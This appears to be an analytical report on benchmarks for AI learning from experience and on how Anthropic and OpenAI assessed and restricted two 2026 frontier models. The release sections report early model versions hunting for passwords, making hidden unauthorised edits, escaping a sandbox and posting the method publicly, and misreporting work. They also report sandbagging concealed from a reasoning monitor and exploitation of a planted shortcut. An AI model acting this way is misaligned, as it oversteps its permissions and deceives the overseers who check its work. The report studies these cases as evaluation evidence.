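| Sales forecasting | 12 | Growth rates and the effect of prices |

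Two or three experts reviewed each domain to check that the work was realistic and that earlier items would help with later ones. Putting existing test questions in a row wouldn't work, because solving one maths problem usually does little to help with the next.

The system does each series twice. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other it starts afresh on every item. For item t, the learning gain is

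g(t) = r(t, with experience) − r(t, without experience)

where r is the score. A hard item lowers both scores, so most of the effect of difficulty cancels out. Epoch AI's ablated learning score uses the same principle, but its short run includes one game of practice, while here the comparison run includes none.

In the database domain, the system can use up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer earns 1 − (queries used / 15). Suppose a system needs three queries without experience and one with it. It scores 0.80 and 0.93, so the gain is 0.13. To compare domains, the researchers divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

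normalised gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

If every question went like this one, the normalised gain would be 0.133/0.20, or 67%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only the full record of its earlier work in its context, scored 25.4% across the six domains. With the same method, GPT-5.4 scored 20.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 19.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6.2%. ACE, which maintains a collection of written lessons, scored only 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost an average of $62.80 per domain, about twice as much as the best system. This fits what Li and colleagues found with Kimi K3. All of these models are older than Opus 5 and Astra, so the benchmark's published results don't show how well current frontier models learn.

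The average also doesn't show how much the gains differed between domains. In sales forecasting, the winning system had clearly improved by the third item, and in radio monitoring it improved steadily. It gained very little in disease forecasting, software repair and poker. In the database domain, much of the gain came from questions that the system failed completely without experience.

Some of the series change partway through. After 20 database questions, for instance, the researchers move some of the data to new columns and tables, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong. They calculate the gain on the first item after a change, which shows whether old knowledge is still useful, separately from the gain on later items, which shows how well the system adapts. GPT-5.4 with its full record gained almost nothing on the first item after a change, so its overall gain came mostly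 from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

In a talk published by Snorkel AI, the project's leader, Parth Asawa, described a simpler failure. An agent's sales forecast was too high, so it lowered the next one, which was too low. It then went back to the first forecast instead of trying something in between. Asawa also acknowledged that a weak system can show a large gain because it starts from a low score, so he recommends looking at the gain alongside the total score and the cost.

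### What each measure would miss

| | MechEval | Learn2Play Bench | Continual Learning Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of experience | One operation of a mechanic | One complete game | One item of work |
| Main measure of learning | Exposures needed for 80% accuracy | Late minus early score, and slope | Score with experience minus score without |
| Human baseline | No | Yes | No |

MechEval is the only one of the three that directly reports how much experience a system needs. But because the system follows someone else's moves, the test can't detect poor exploration. A system might need only five exposures to learn what a tile does, yet never step on it when choosing its own moves. Onoda and colleagues have tested only small specialised networks. They say MechEval could score the programs that language models write to simulate a game, which would make it more relevant to frontier models.

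Learn2Play Bench includes exploration but, as with EBR-bench, very fast learning can look like prior knowledge in its results. An agent that works out the rules halfway through its first game and plays perfectly from then on will show little improvement between games.

Two systems can have the same average gain in Continual Learning Bench even if one starts to benefit from experience much later. Suppose one system gains 0.1 on each of the last 30 of 40 database questions and another gains 0.2 on each of the last 15. Both have a total gain of 3, but the first began to benefit after 10 questions and the second after 25. The benchmark's item-by-item curves show this difference, so an evaluator could use MechEval's method to count the items a system needs before its gain stays above a chosen level. The gain also excludes anything the system learns while working on a single item, because it can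 learn that in both runs.

Both tests of language models could miss slow learning. Learn2Play Bench stops after ten games at most, and the longest series in Continual Learning Bench has 120 items, so a skill that takes a thousand attempts to learn would look like one the model can't learn. Both tests also keep the weights fixed or rely on systems that do. If updating the weights helps large models as much as it helped WARC, a model that seems to learn slowly in these tests could learn much faster once someone trained it on its own attempts.

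## Generating games and rulebooks that no model has seen

A learning test works only while its tasks are new to the model. Once someone publishes a game, descriptions and solutions spread online, and developers may collect them as training data for their next models. Developers rarely disclose what that data contains, so an outside evaluator can't check whether it includes a particular game.

Keeping games private, as the ARC Prize Foundation does, only partly solves the problem. Handmade games take a long time to replace, and a developer can still train on similar games, as Ning suspected had happened with Opus 5. In 2025, Ying and colleagues proposed treating a benchmark as a process for producing games, so that evaluators could replace games as they became familiar.

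### What a new game should be like

The first of the proposal's three requirements is the structured novelty described earlier, with hidden or changing rules that make the player experiment and keep revising what it knows. Some games should also share a principle, such as gravity, so that an evaluator can check whether learning one game speeds up learning the next.

Second, ordinary people must be able to learn the games. This makes a human baseline possible and rules out games that are new only because their rules are arbitrary. Third, the games must vary in what the player learns (such as physics or the intentions of other characters) and in how the player can learn it (by experiment, from written instructions or by watching someone else).

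The first two requirements partly conflict. People find a game intuitive because it resembles things they already know, and a model trained on human writing knows many of the same things. Ying and colleagues recommend making new games by altering or combining popular ones, which takes less work than starting from nothing. An evaluator who does this has to check that the result still leaves the player something to learn.

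### AI GameStore: popular games in new versions

Lance Ying also led a project that put part of the proposal into practice. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 games adapted from ones people already play. The team took the top 100 games in five categories of Apple's App Store in each of 15 countries, and added 500 independent games from Steam, a shop for computer games. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then selected those that would work as short browser games with a score and that require little specialised knowledge.

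Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description of the original. After automatic tests for bugs, one of the researchers played the game and told the model what to fix, which took 4.7 rounds on average. Making each game took about 30 minutes in total.

The researchers gave people and models the same amount of experience. Each of 106 people played ten games for two minutes each, without returning to any of them. Seven models got two minutes of game time per run. Models respond too slowly to play in real time, so the game paused every second while the model read recent screenshots and its own notes and chose its next actions. The models therefore had far more time to think, and took 12 to 18 times as long as people to get through a game.

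For each game, the researchers set the median human score at 100 and expressed the model's score on that scale, with a minimum of 1. They then took the geometric mean over all the games, which weights failures heavily. For example, a model that matches the median person in half the games and scores the minimum in the other half gets √(100 × 1) = 10, although its ordinary average is about 50.

| Model | Score (median person = 100) |
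|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.7 |

The models scored less than a tenth of the human level overall, but their results varied by game. They made almost no progress in 30 to 40% of the games and mostly reached 10 to 30% of the human level in the rest. A model with a score of 1 on 35 games and 20 on the other 65 would have a geometric mean of about 7, which is close to the actual results.

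The models did about as badly in games where timing hardly matters, so slow reactions don't explain the gap. Some of the failures happened because the models didn't learn. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids, the player can pour a colour only onto the same colour. People tried forbidden pours at first but soon stopped, while GPT-5.2 often kept repeating them.

### How new the adapted games are

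The researchers wanted their versions to stay close to the originals, so they asked 25 people to rate how similar the mechanics were on a scale from 0 to 100. The average similarity was 85.6 to the original game and 16.8 to an unrelated one. Such close copies make a poor test of learning, because a model that has read about Angry Birds already knows most of what it needs to play a copy of it. The researchers point out that a model that knows the original still doesn't know the new version's layouts, controls and levels. But the player has few rules to discover, because the game is a new instance or variant of a familiar one.

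The researchers' own ratings support this. Three of them rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much the player had to work out hidden rules. A 0 meant the rules were stated or obvious, and a 1 meant the setting was highly familiar. The average was 0.52. Discovering rules was the main demand in only three of the 100 games. The models scored 4.2 in those three games and 15.5 in the 17 games that mainly required visual processing, but three games are too few to show that hidden rules caused the difference.

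AI GameStore therefore mostly measures how well a model plays a new version of a familiar kind of game. It also ranked the seven models in nearly the same order as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of many abilities (the rank correlation was 0.94). With so few models, the agreement could be partly luck, but it suggests the benchmark adds little information about learning in particular.

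A small side experiment came closer to the 2025 proposal. Two students each played some of the games and suggested new mechanics, producing variants of 30 games in all. In one of the originals, a mouse collects cheese while a cat moves along a platform. In the variant, the cat can chase the mouse anywhere but has a limited field of view. A player who isn't told this has to discover it. The researchers didn't use the variants to test models.

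The process is fast enough to produce games for one particular model. At 30 minutes each, 50 games would take 25 hours to make, and setting the human baseline with ten people per game would take about 17 hours of play. An evaluator could do this after the developer finished training the model, which would rule out memorised solutions. The model would still know the original games, so the evaluator would have to use variants with hidden mechanics.

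The newest model in the published results is Opus 4.6, which scored 12.5 on the ten public games with Claude Code as its harness. Opus 4.5 scored 5.9 on the same games with the standard harness. Both the model and the harness changed, so it isn't clear which helped. The results also predate the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, and don't show whether models such as Astra would do much better here too.

### gg-bench: games invented by a language model

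In an earlier project, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) left even the ideas for the games to a language model. For *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, they had OpenAI's o1 write 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games and turn them into programs, for $1,162. They removed games that crashed, never ended or were too large to compute.

For each remaining game, the researchers trained a program by self-play. It played against earlier versions of itself for a million steps, and they saved it at four stages. They kept the game only if one saved version beat another in more than 80% of their matches, and made the loser the opponent for the language models. This guaranteed that a good enough player could win. Only 126 games passed all the checks.

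The language models received the rulebook, the current position and a list of legal moves, and played each game 30 times. GPT-4o won 8.9% of its matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.5%. Models trained to reason before answering did much better, with 31.1% for o3-mini, 32.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 36.3% for o1.

These win rates are mainly of historical interest, because all of the models are at least a year and a half old. They were also poor evidence about learning at the time, because the benchmark measured how well a model could plan from a written rulebook. The models had the rules from the start and received no record of earlier matches, so they had no way to improve between the first match and the thirtieth. The researchers tested no people, and the opponent had trained for between 250,000 and a million steps, depending on which saved version they used.

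Some of the games also need less thought than their rules suggest. In Isolation, two players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, and may not claim a square next to one already taken. A player wins by leaving the opponent without a move. The first player can always win by claiming the middle square and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other side of it. Mirroring is a standard trick in mathematical puzzles, so a model that recognises the trick has nothing to learn, even if it has never seen this exact game. Another game, Elemental Clash, is an elaborate form of rock-paper-scissors.

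Verma and colleagues used software that detects plagiarism in programs to check the games for copying. For a typical game, the closest match among the other generated games had a similarity of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 in example sets of plagiarised programs. The software compared the generated games only with each other, so the result is evidence that they are varied but doesn't show that they differ from existing games. The researchers left the games' originality to future work.

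Their filters probably made the games more conventional. Number games rose from 20% of the collection to 37%, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%, probably because their winning conditions are harder to program. When GPT-4o rather than o1 wrote the games, only ten of 1,000 passed the filters, and eight of those were nearly identical to tic-tac-toe. Verma and colleagues took the difference as a sign that better models will write better games. They may be right, but a model's ideas for games come from its training data, and the models under test probably share much of that data.

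AI GameStore later warned, citing gg-bench, that fully automatic generation can produce games with little structure or little connection to what people do. It still used a language model to program the games, but took the ideas from human designers and had people play every game.

### CL-bench: invented laws and manuals

Much of what a released model might learn would come from documents, and CL-bench tests that kind of learning directly. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, published it in February. It contains 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks that a model can solve only by using those documents. Specialists spent about 20 hours on each set and its tasks, or roughly 10,000 hours in total.

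Testers had three ways to get material that models wouldn't know. They could invent something, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language. They could alter something real, such as a historical event or a mathematical definition. Or they could use recent or obscure material, such as the manual for a new product.

These kinds of material stay new for different lengths of time. A recent manual becomes training data once developers collect newer text. Invented material stays unknown until the benchmark gets into the training data, which could happen soon because the researchers have published it. Altered material has another advantage, because a model that relies on its memory will get the answer wrong.

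In one task, the model receives the manual for an invented system of delivery drones. A user wants to send hazardous goods in gusting wind and asks the model to skip the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro refused to use the command because it wasn't in the manual. But its alternative left out the airspace request that the manual requires, as well as the details of the drone and destination. The response met two of the four criteria, so it failed the task.

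A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. At launch, ten models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 solved the most, with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%.

These figures make the models' learning look worse than it was. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others. Its chance of solving a typical task is then

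0.9^16.6 ≈ 0.17

So a model that gets nine out of ten details right could score about the same as the average model did. The models probably got a smaller share of details right than that, because mistakes tend to cluster in the same answers. The criteria also cover formatting, so a model can learn everything in a document and still fail because it formatted its answer incorrectly. Between 33% and 46% of the failed answers contained format errors, depending on the model.

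### Whether an invented law is new

Dou and colleagues tested their claim of novelty by giving a model the tasks without the documents, and the model solved fewer than 1% of them. This is a better check than any that AI GameStore or gg-bench used. Like a learning gain, it compares scores with and without the new information.

However, strict scoring makes the check easy to pass. A fictional country's contract law might be the same as a real country's, except that a buyer has 19 days to complain. Without the document, a model might get everything right except the deadline and still fail the task. The check therefore establishes that the model needed the document, but not how much of it was new to the model.

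The results by subject suggest that familiarity may have helped. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks about applying legal and regulatory texts, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%, but most models solved fewer than 15% of those about new mathematical systems. A fictional statute probably has much the same parts as a real one, while a new mathematical system may not closely resemble any existing one. But the models did much worse at giving legal advice, which also involves law, and for Qwen 3 Max the difference was more than 25 percentage points. Dou and colleagues explain that looking up an explicit rule is easier than weighing evidence and applying principles to a complicated case. Both explanations may be partly right. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to rate how closely each document resembles real ones.

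The models solved only 11.8% of the most difficult tasks, which involved finding patterns in data or working in a simulated environment. These tasks are the most similar to games with hidden rules, because the documents don't state the answer, but not all of their content is new. One involves charged particles in a magnetic field, and a model can analyse their motion with standard physics.

CL-bench has no human baseline. The specialists who wrote the material already know the answers, and other people may lack the background to understand it. Dou and colleagues suggest giving novices a fixed time to study the documents. Until someone does this, we can't tell from a score of 17.2% whether models learn from documents worse than people do.

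### Scores since February

Epoch AI tracks CL-bench using its public leaderboard. Wizwand's *CL-Bench*, a page that collects benchmark results, listed a best score of about 26% in June 2026, roughly two points above GPT-5.1's result at launch. The page doesn't identify the model, so this is weak evidence that progress was slow. The score also predates Opus 5 and Astra, so it can't show whether the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores came with better learning from documents.

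A companion benchmark from the same teams has 405 tasks and replaces professional documents with everyday messages, scattered notes and records of people's activities, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life*. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports that in the spring, twelve models solved 14.5% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.5 came first with 22.2%, and at about the same time scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. The scales are too different for a direct comparison, but GPT-5.5 could evidently learn something from unfamiliar text even though it learned almost nothing useful from playing unfamiliar games.

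*CLBench-V*, a July 2026 version with images, reduces the work of writing new material by automating part of it. But some of its tasks are converted from existing public benchmarks, which models may have seen in training, so the material is less novel. The best of six models scored only 0.28.

### What the benchmarks deliver of the 2025 proposal

| Requirement | AI GameStore | gg-bench | CL-bench |
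|---|---|---|---|
| The player has to discover rules or goals | In a few games | No | In some tasks, from data or simulations |
| Ordinary people can learn it | Yes, 106 people played | Not tested | Not tested |
| Variety | Many genres, but mostly tests of timing and vision | Mostly number and board games | 18 subject areas, all in text |
| Effort to make new material | About 30 minutes per game | Almost none | About 20 hours per set of documents |

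The three benchmarks match the proposal most closely in producing new material and least closely in hiding the rules. Games with hidden rules are harder to produce because someone has to confirm that players can discover the rules. A person can check a game with stated rules by comparing the program with the description, as Verma and colleagues did for ten of their games. For a game with hidden rules, the designer also needs people who haven't read the program to play it.

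The benchmarks also don't measure how many attempts a model needs to reach average human performance, as Ying and colleagues recommended. AI GameStore comes closest, because its researchers recorded scores throughout the two minutes. In the ten public games, people made steady progress, while the models often stopped improving early or made no progress. Two minutes is too short to tell whether a model would have caught up with more practice.

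An evaluator could adapt CL-bench's novelty check to games by showing the model the opening screen before the first move, asking it to predict the rules, and discarding any game whose rules it mostly guessed. Liu and colleagues counted the mechanics that players understood in advance, which suggests that this check is practical. The evaluator would have to repeat it for every new model, since a new model may correctly guess rules that earlier models did not.

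## What decided the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Cybersecurity tests most influenced how Anthropic and OpenAI released two of their strongest models in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited its most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. Neither company cited a learning test as a reason for its decision.

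Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set capability thresholds for a few kinds of severe harm, such as the production of biological weapons. Both companies publish these frameworks, along with system cards, which are long reports on a model's tests and safeguards.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review before internal use

During training, early signs of Mythos Preview's abilities worried Anthropic enough to delay wide use of the model by its own staff. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff could previously use a new model as soon as tests run during training showed it was ready. This time, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of internal tools such as Claude Code for 24 hours. A model can run commands on Anthropic's systems through those tools, so it could do damage before any outside release.

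During the 24 hours, staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. An automated auditor put the model through simulated situations, including a version in which researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Staff replayed a week of real requests to Anthropic's coding agents and checked for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They also measured how well the model could evade safeguards and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights.

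The team found no evidence that the model consistently pursued unwanted goals, and the model refused to steal its weights even under pressure. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have done steps it had made up. Research leaders reviewed the results, and Anthropic opened the model to internal use on 24 February.

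None of these tests measured how fast the model learned. The full version of ARC-AGI-3 came out a month later, so Anthropic couldn't have used it for this decision.

Anthropic acknowledges that the review missed the most worrying behaviour, which staff discovered only after they started using the model. Early versions searched the memory of running programs for passwords. One edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the edit history. In a test, a simulated user told another early version to escape from a sealed computer and send a message to the researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions.

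Anthropic thinks the review missed this behaviour because it was rare and mostly occurred in long sessions, which the automated auditor doesn't imitate well. Because of the 24-hour limit, the team also concentrated on the most obvious failures. Anthropic reports no sign that Mythos Preview had learned new skills in the meantime, so a learning test probably wouldn't have predicted these incidents.

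### Why Anthropic restricted access

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview mainly because, in tests, the model found zero-days (previously unknown security flaws) in major operating systems and web browsers, and worked out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic concluded that these skills would help defenders but could also speed up attacks if anyone could use the model. It therefore offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

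Older benchmarks were little help in judging how large the danger was. Mythos Preview attempted each of 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, ten times and solved them every time. Anthropic relied more on tests with real software, including Firefox 147. It gave the model Firefox crashes in 50 categories and asked it to turn one of them into a working attack, with five attempts starting from each category, or 250 in total.

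Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, whichever category the model started from. Anthropic then removed the crashes caused by those flaws and repeated the test, and Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Altogether, it could exploit four different flaws, while Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so a success didn't mean the model could take over an ordinary user's computer.

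The less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better once the two flaws were gone. After reading a few records, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had recognised the flaws as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored the alternatives more thoroughly without them. The models that played Earthborne Rangers had a similar weakness, since they kept returning to one type of deck. The result of a test of a harmful skill can therefore depend on how well a model explores, even if the test doesn't measure learning separately.

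Outside testers found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed at a similar exercise on industrial control systems and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox, a sealed environment for running programs. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the testers treated their results as a lower bound. Users with larger budgets might get better results than the testers did, even if the model learned no faster than its predecessors.

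Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Under that policy, it had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It held the model back because of the model's cybersecurity results, though no threshold obliged it to. Anthropic could have responded the same way to an alarming learning-test result, but its account of the decision mentions no such result.

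### The check for a jump in capability

Anthropic also checked whether its models had started to improve faster than before. This is similar to watching for a sudden rise in learning ability, but the check compares the skills of successive models, not how fast each one learns.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research enough to fit roughly two years of progress into one. A steady trend in general progress would be good evidence that a model is below the threshold, since AI can't have sped up progress much if the trend hasn't changed. A faster trend would need further investigation, because people or extra computing power might be responsible.

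To measure the trend, Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number per model. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have taken every test, so the calculation estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. This approach is called item response theory. In a common form, the expected score is

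expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model should score 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 98% at four units above and 99% at five. An easy benchmark therefore hardly distinguishes between strong models. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its position on the index was very uncertain.

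Anthropic plotted each model that had set a new high against time. It then fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and compared their slopes:

slope ratio = recent rate of improvement / earlier rate of improvement

For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before the break between the lines and by 25 points a year after it, the ratio would be 2.5. Anthropic calculated the ratio with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got values between 1.86 and 4.3.

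All three results indicate faster progress, but by different amounts. The recent line is based on very few models, perhaps only two when the break comes at the immediate predecessor, so one uncertain estimate can change the slope considerably. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic considers the largest source of uncertainty.

Anthropic accepted that its progress had accelerated but concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said that earlier models had given them no significant help. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would not be enough to double the overall rate of progress, because research also depends on computing power. Several early claims that the model had made major discoveries on its own also turned out to be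 exaggerated.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but the public can't check them because Anthropic keeps the advances secret, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. The trend is also limited as evidence because it covers the work that led up to Mythos Preview, so it can't show how much the model will speed up work on its successors.

Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's daily experience, which was that the model couldn't replace its researchers, especially the senior ones. But in a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

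The index had no apparent effect on the decision to restrict access. It would also be a poor way to detect a jump in learning ability, because even if it included a learning test, that test would be one of hundreds of benchmarks. A model that learned much faster than its predecessor but improved at the usual rate on everything else would hardly stand out from the trend.

### The nearest thing to a learning test

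Two of the tests of Mythos Preview used unpublished material, as a good learning test does. In one, the model received a small set of measurements of how well different RNA sequences performed a function. It had to work out how sequence related to performance, predict the results for other sequences and design new ones that performed as well as possible. It had little information about what the sequences were, which limited how much it could rely on existing knowledge.

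This test also compared the model with leading specialists in machine learning for biology. Anthropic told them to spend no more than two to three hours on the task and gave the model a similar amount of time. Averaged over eight attempts, Mythos Preview did better than three quarters of the specialists at both prediction and design, but not as well as the best of them.

The task requires learning from data, so in a broad sense it is a learning test. But Anthropic didn't measure how the model's results changed as it saw more measurements, or how well it would have done without them. A high score could therefore come from Mythos Preview's existing skill at building statistical models. Anthropic treated the result as an early indicator of whether a model could help create new biological weapons. It decided that Mythos Preview was below the threshold for that ability, largely because experts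 found it weak at work that required new approaches.

In the other test, outside researchers gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem that they had solved but not published. It rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers thought an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four. They cautioned that the problem was unusually well suited to AI because the model could quickly check whether an idea worked. The result is evidence that Mythos Preview could discover things in unfamiliar work, but the testers used it to judge research skill, and Anthropic did not cite it when explaining the restricted release.

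### OpenAI's pauses in August

OpenAI held up work on Astra and its successors for more than one reason. The first was that OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some training for it and other models.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Paused some training for two weeks to make its systems more secure |
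| 7 August | Announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on it that didn't meet new security rules |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra had reached the Critical level |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases the company's August warning on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and says the company could not rule out the Critical level.

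OpenAI used this evidence cautiously, tightening its controls before it was sure that Astra had reached the threshold. The controls included isolated test environments, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of its reasoning and actions. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back larger training runs for future versions until it had set stricter safety and security requirements for them. None of the pauses was a response to how fast Astra learned.

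### The evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be too high because Astra's training data included information about some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and exploited a different one from a later year.

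OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's best score on this version was 31.5%, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol later scored 5.5%. During the test, Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. Astra can't have memorised any of these flaws, but it had already learned about V8, so the new version tested an existing skill on new examples.

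OpenAI's experts also gave Astra targets that included a widely used browser and an operating system, both well protected. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas about how to proceed. Astra could use up to 64 subagents. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained greater privileges on the operating system in less than 12 hours.

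Fast learning would help in runs this long, because a model has to discover a lot about its target and remember it. But the times don't measure learning. The second browser attack took less time partly because Astra started with an attack that almost worked. To calculate how much Astra gained from learning, OpenAI would have needed to give a fresh copy of Astra the official browser from the beginning.

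The outside company Irregular got somewhat less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target, and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" protected systems, while the successes OpenAI describes in detail involve only two. It may have more evidence, because it is withholding details of flaws that maintainers haven't fixed yet. Treating Astra as Critical was still reasonable, since the two successes were serious and underestimating the model could lead to great harm.

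### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating, but the rating required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group, decided that these were sufficient. The company trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added software that can stop a task if the model seems to be attacking something or exceeding its instructions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that these checks might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

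At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a trial attack under its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

The safeguards block whole categories of cybersecurity help, so many of them would still apply if Astra became better at hacking after its release. Faster learning is a bigger concern in areas where OpenAI has put a model below a threshold and therefore uses weaker safeguards. For Astra, these thresholds included Critical in biology and High in AI self-improvement.

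Tests of Astra's behaviour also helped OpenAI argue that it could release a model with dangerous skills. They measured whether Astra respected limits, which a learning test wouldn't show. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and planted a tempting shortcut in the test software. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, similar in purpose to Anthropic's review.

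### Learning from biological data

The tests in OpenAI's safety assessment that most resembled learning tests were in biology. Four of them used laboratory data to check whether Astra could help an expert design a dangerous new organism. In most of these four, the model studied some of the measurements and then predicted others.

For example, one test used 411 mutations of a human protein. The researchers showed the model the effects of about half of them, and it had to predict the effects of the rest. Another test used data on viruses and bacterial DNA as they evolved together over 30 days. The model saw the data up to a given day and predicted which mutations would appear next.

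The table compares Astra with its predecessor, using OpenAI's reported result that came closest to the threshold.

| What the model had to predict | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
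| Which mutations will appear next (lower is better) | 11.35 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra stayed below the Critical level on all four tests. It clearly improved on its predecessor in only one test, did about the same in two and did worse in the other. Its ARC-AGI-3 score, however, was much higher than its predecessor's. This is some evidence that a large improvement in learning unfamiliar games doesn't bring an equal improvement in learning from laboratory data.

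One pair of models is too little evidence to conclude much more. The biology tests depend on specialist knowledge as well as learning, and the data may not contain enough information for very accurate predictions. Astra's cybersecurity skills did improve sharply at the same time as its ARC-AGI-3 score. Better learning may have contributed to both, or OpenAI may have trained the model more in both areas.

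The test with evolving viruses could have provided a learning curve, because the model saw more data at each step. OpenAI reports only one overall score, so readers can't tell whether Astra's predictions improved as the experiment went on. OpenAI set the thresholds with help from a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to revise them.

OpenAI used these scores to conclude that Astra didn't need Critical safeguards in biology. The scores didn't lead it to delay Astra or limit access to it. OpenAI presented the tests as tests of biological skill, but if they count as learning tests, then one kind of learning test contributed to the decision to release Astra.

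Low scores are also reassuring only if the model did its best. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide that it was doing this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. Astra didn't hide its behaviour when it knew about the monitor but hadn't been told to hide, so this is evidence that it can hide deliberate mistakes, not that it tends to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed, which would be just as much of a problem for a learning test.

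### ARC-AGI-3 as a product benchmark

OpenAI used a learning test in presenting Astra to the public, since its launch announcement included the ARC Prize Foundation's praise. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, doesn't mention ARC-AGI-3. Neither do its August warning, *Path to Astra* or the part of the system card on dangerous capabilities.

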